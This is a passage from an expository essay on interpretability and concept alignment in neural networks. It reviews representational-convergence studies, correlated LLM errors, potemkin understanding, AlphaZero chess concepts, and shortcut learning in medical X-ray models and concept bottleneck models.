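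Swaps also can't distinguish between two concepts that agree on every input we use. For example, they can't distinguish "same" from "same, or oval then circle" if we never use an oval followed by a circle.

A swap that doesn't change the answer is also hard to interpret. Suppose three parts of a network each compute whether the second pair matches, and the network's answer follows the majority. Changing only one of the three parts would not affect the answer, even though the network uses all of them.

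## Comparisons between models, people and systems in use

To test a network by swapping activations, researchers need an algorithm to compare it with. For most concepts they don't have one, because nobody can write down the steps for recognising a horse or a lung disease. They can still compare the network with another network, with people, or with its own results on data from somewhere else.

### Do better models become more alike?

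In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks learn to represent the world that produces them.

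Two networks may have different numbers of activations, so we can't compare them one activation at a time. Huh and colleagues instead check whether the networks treat the same inputs as similar. They take $n$ pictures with captions, then find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of its caption in a language model. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for item $i$, the score is

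$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the item is a lighthouse. Its neighbours are a chimney, a church tower and a pier in the vision model, and a pier, a harbour and a fishing boat in the language model. The two sets share only the pier, so the lighthouse scores 1/3.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also had more in common with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten per picture, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

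They expect convergence partly because there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few. (For the same reason, adding products to the digit task ruled out one of the wrong namings.) They also prove that it happens in an idealised world, for networks that learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the best such network, the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

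$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}.$$

If $a$ occurs 1% of the time in general but 10% of the time near $b$, the ratio is 10 and the similarity is about 2.3. In this world, each event has exactly one picture and one caption, so the probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, and a vision network and a language network end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture corresponds to "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues themselves give.

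Even if the models converged completely, one of the earlier ambiguities would remain. The score depends only on how similar the inputs are to each other in each network's activations, and rotating the activations doesn't change that. The two models of the discs would therefore get a perfect score, even though one has size and brightness as its latents and the other has mixtures of them.

### How much of the agreement survives

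*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even if the networks have nothing in common. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

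To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time, and replaced each real score $s$ with

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Correcting a raw score of 0.30 against a threshold of 0.20 gives 0.125. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When the score measured shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

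In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours are converging in much detail. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a car's nearest neighbours might be other vehicles because the set contained nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Measured with ten neighbours, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pictures to 0.008 on 15 million.

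This is still far above chance, which would give less than one in a million. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall, because pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of pictures as neighbours, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They also found that for recent language models, the original trend didn't continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge but partly continued on two of the original measures of language ability.

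Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. One of their own results fits this conclusion less well. They measured how closely vision and language models agree on the order of similarities between pictures, as a percentage of the agreement between two vision models. Agreement was 51% to 58% across all the pictures and 77% to 85% within single categories, where one would expect the details to matter most.

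Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. Two networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but they can have the same neighbours and different distances. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can by itself remove a trend when applied to the best score over many layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. They therefore consider it an open question whether networks are converging on the same distances.

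A fourth study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compared the shortest networks of links that would connect all the inputs in each model, and found that these were converging too. This mostly repeats the earlier evidence that models agree about neighbours, and adds little about the overall layout, because such a network always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues report that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the models shared.

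All of this concerns whether the models' concepts match each other, and the evidence is good only for coarse concepts such as "vehicle".

### Why agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Models that agree with each other may share the same errors. Many AI models learn from overlapping collections of internet data, and Koepke and colleagues think this overlap is enough to explain the coarse agreement between them. Training objectives also matter. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that similarities between vision models carried over from one set of pictures to another better for some objectives than for others.

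*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that agreement between models doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. Two models could both have a state that fires for horses and for cows in the dark.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides direct evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. It gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about law. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

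The table below shows how much this matters for two hypothetical models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with three wrong options. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, both are wrong on 15% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 13% |
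| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 2% |
| Only one right | 32% | 10% |
| Chance of being right, if they agree | 98% | 85% |

Agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right if the errors are independent, but it raises the chance only from 80% to 85% if they are shared.

Language models' forecasting errors also tend to be more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three language models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so we can't expect better models to be more independent.

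Agreement between models is better evidence that their concepts are right when the models could easily have gone wrong in different ways. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins with different designs and types of input. Their representations were significantly aligned, and the better models were more alike. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two chatbots. But many models of molecules and materials learn from the results of the same approximate quantum calculations, so some of their similarity could come from errors in those calculations.

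Models can also agree with each other and differ from people. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 language models listed properties of abstract concepts. Their lists correlated well with each other but very poorly with people's lists. The models mentioned feelings and other internal states less often than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. This is only indirect evidence about whether the models' concepts match people's, because two people can list different properties of justice and still agree about which acts are just. The models' ratings of concepts agreed with people's reasonably well.

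### The right definition and the wrong examples

A more direct test of match is to ask models which cases a concept covers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work for people. Although a student could in principle misunderstand a concept in endless ways, people make only certain kinds of mistake, so a few questions are enough to test understanding. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

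Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if a person who answers all of them correctly must have the concept. Let $f^*$ be the correct way to classify examples and $\mathcal F_h$ the set of ways in which people might classify them. Then $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\text{imply}\quad f=f^*.$$

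The guarantee depends on $\mathcal F_h$, so a model that can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do might pass the exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Seven language models were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone for each concept was its definition, which the models gave correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, the models then had to classify examples, write new ones under given conditions, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it.

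The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is on a different scale because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing, which is right half the time, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the classifications were wrong. A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues mention doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, so the writing and editing rates are probably ordinary error rates.

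The post's main criticism is that the study has no human baseline, and this seems right. The study's argument relies on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues address this only by printing examples of failures that they think no competent person would make. The post's author still expects people to make fewer errors than the models did.

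Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent concept that differed from ours. Each model wrote an example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, judged whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5's classifications didn't follow any single rule, so neither model had a single concept to compare with ours.

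In an automated test, the models wrote questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The overall failure rate was 0.62 on the same doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model that grades its own answer as wrong must have made a mistake in either the answer or the grading. But the mistake could be an arithmetic slip that has little to do with the concept. The two tests also gave conflicting results. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had two of the three lowest failure rates on this test, and o3-mini's was 0.66.

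The study is good evidence that a correct definition from a language model doesn't guarantee a matching concept. *Beyond Prediction* found the opposite failure, in which models labelled cases better than their stated rules did. The study's rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which much more capable models have since replaced. The reasoning models' low inconsistency is a reason to expect newer models to do better on at least part of the test.

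### Chess concepts that people didn't have

A mismatch with human concepts isn't always a fault in the model. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players might not have.

Researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They found candidates by comparing positions reached through moves it selected with positions reached through moves it searched but did not select. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. These tests removed directions that made no difference to play and concepts that players already knew.

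Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, they did better on new ones illustrating the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any of the concepts.

These concepts are probably apt by the standard of winning games. If they are really new, they can't match the meaning of any existing chess term, so a researcher who had probed only for familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, would have missed them. However, four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The study also doesn't show that the grandmasters learned the concept that the direction represents, since they might have learned a simpler rule that picks the same moves in those positions.

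### Chest drains, hospitals and beer

For systems that people use, the most worrying case is a wrong concept with a good test score. Medical imaging has the clearest examples. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, most patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain in the picture.

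Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network trained on this collection had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, the untreated patients a hospital would most want to find.

If the network's output means "pneumothorax", it isn't very accurate, and the overall score doesn't show where it fails. If it means something closer to "treated pneumothorax", it is more accurate, but that isn't what doctors want to detect. As with the digit sums, the training data did little to favor one concept over the other. The gap in scores doesn't prove that the network relies on drains, because the two groups of patients could differ in other ways. A researcher could test this by editing a drain into or out of an X-ray and checking whether the output changes.

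A network can also do well by recognising where a picture was taken. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from the first system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the second. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would give an AUROC of 0.86, because most of those with pneumonia came from the first system and most of those without it came from the second.

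Networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, using cues such as the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right. The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new pictures from the two hospitals and 0.82 on pictures from a third. "Taken at the first hospital" is an apt concept for predicting labels in that collection, but it stops being useful when the network is used elsewhere.

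In a study from late 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues chose a question that an X-ray can't answer. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, both better than chance. The networks could also predict each patient's sex and race and where the X-ray was taken, all of which are related to diet. Nobody would conclude from the beer score that the networks had found the effects of beer on the knee, but the same score for a disease might have been mistaken for a discovery.

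Newer general-purpose models have a similar problem. In 2025, Yu Gu and colleagues tested leading models on medical questions after removing the images that came with them, and the models often still chose the right answer. Part of their score on such questions must therefore come from the wording or from how common each disease is, and that part is not evidence that they recognise the disease in an image.

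### Concept predictors that look in the wrong place

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, should make this kind of mistake easier to see. The first part of the model predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and the second part uses only those predictions to name the species. If the model makes a mistake, a person can check the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

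On a standard set of bird pictures with 112 concepts, these models got about 97% of the concept labels right. But the labels came from a majority vote over all the pictures of a species, so every crow is labelled "black wings", even when its wings are out of view. To predict these labels well, a network has to infer some of them from the rest of the bird, for example by recognising the species from its head and filling in the usual wing colour.

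*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested whether concept predictors depend only on the relevant part of the input, and found that standard models generally don't. Suppose every black-winged bird in the training data has a yellow bill. A predictor for "yellow bill" could rely only on the wings and make no mistakes on that data, but it would still predict a yellow bill for a black-winged bird with a red one. Training on more varied combinations of concepts helps, because the data then includes black-winged birds whose bills aren't yellow. The paper recommends using large, diverse datasets and not treating concept predictions as conclusive evidence of what is in the picture.

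This makes the model inaccurate on new combinations, though nobody would notice on birds like those in the training data. It also makes the model's explanations misleading, because a person who reads "yellow bill" will assume the model used the bill to produce that description.

Another failure is leakage. The first part of the model usually passes on a number for each concept rather than a yes or no. It could give 0.9 to one species and 0.8 to another. A person would read both as "yes", but the second part could use the difference to tell the species apart. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can do better than chance this way even when the chosen concepts are irrelevant to the task. The number then carries information besides the concept, so it doesn't match the concept's name even if rounding it always gives the right label.

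### Grading against uncertain labels

Researchers can look up the true board or digit in an artificial world, but most of the concepts in this section have no such record. Software labels many large collections of X-rays by searching doctors' reports for the names of diseases, and two radiologists often disagree about the same X-ray. In the study of potemkin understanding, behavioural scientists decided whether posts from an internet forum showed particular psychological biases, which is also partly a matter of judgement.

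Suppose the labels for a disease are wrong in 10% of cases. A detector that was always right about the disease would agree with the labels 90% of the time, but a network that had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, could score higher. So once a score approaches the labels' own accuracy, further improvement may mean the network's concept is moving away from the disease. Researchers can get better labels for some diseases from biopsies or from what happens to the patient later, but no later test could settle whether a forum post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

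These cases also don't show how common wrong concepts are. Researchers looked for drains because they already suspected a problem, and a study that finds no shortcut is less likely to be noticed or published. But the literature also leaves out shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and if one works equally well at every hospital where people test the network, test scores won't reveal it.
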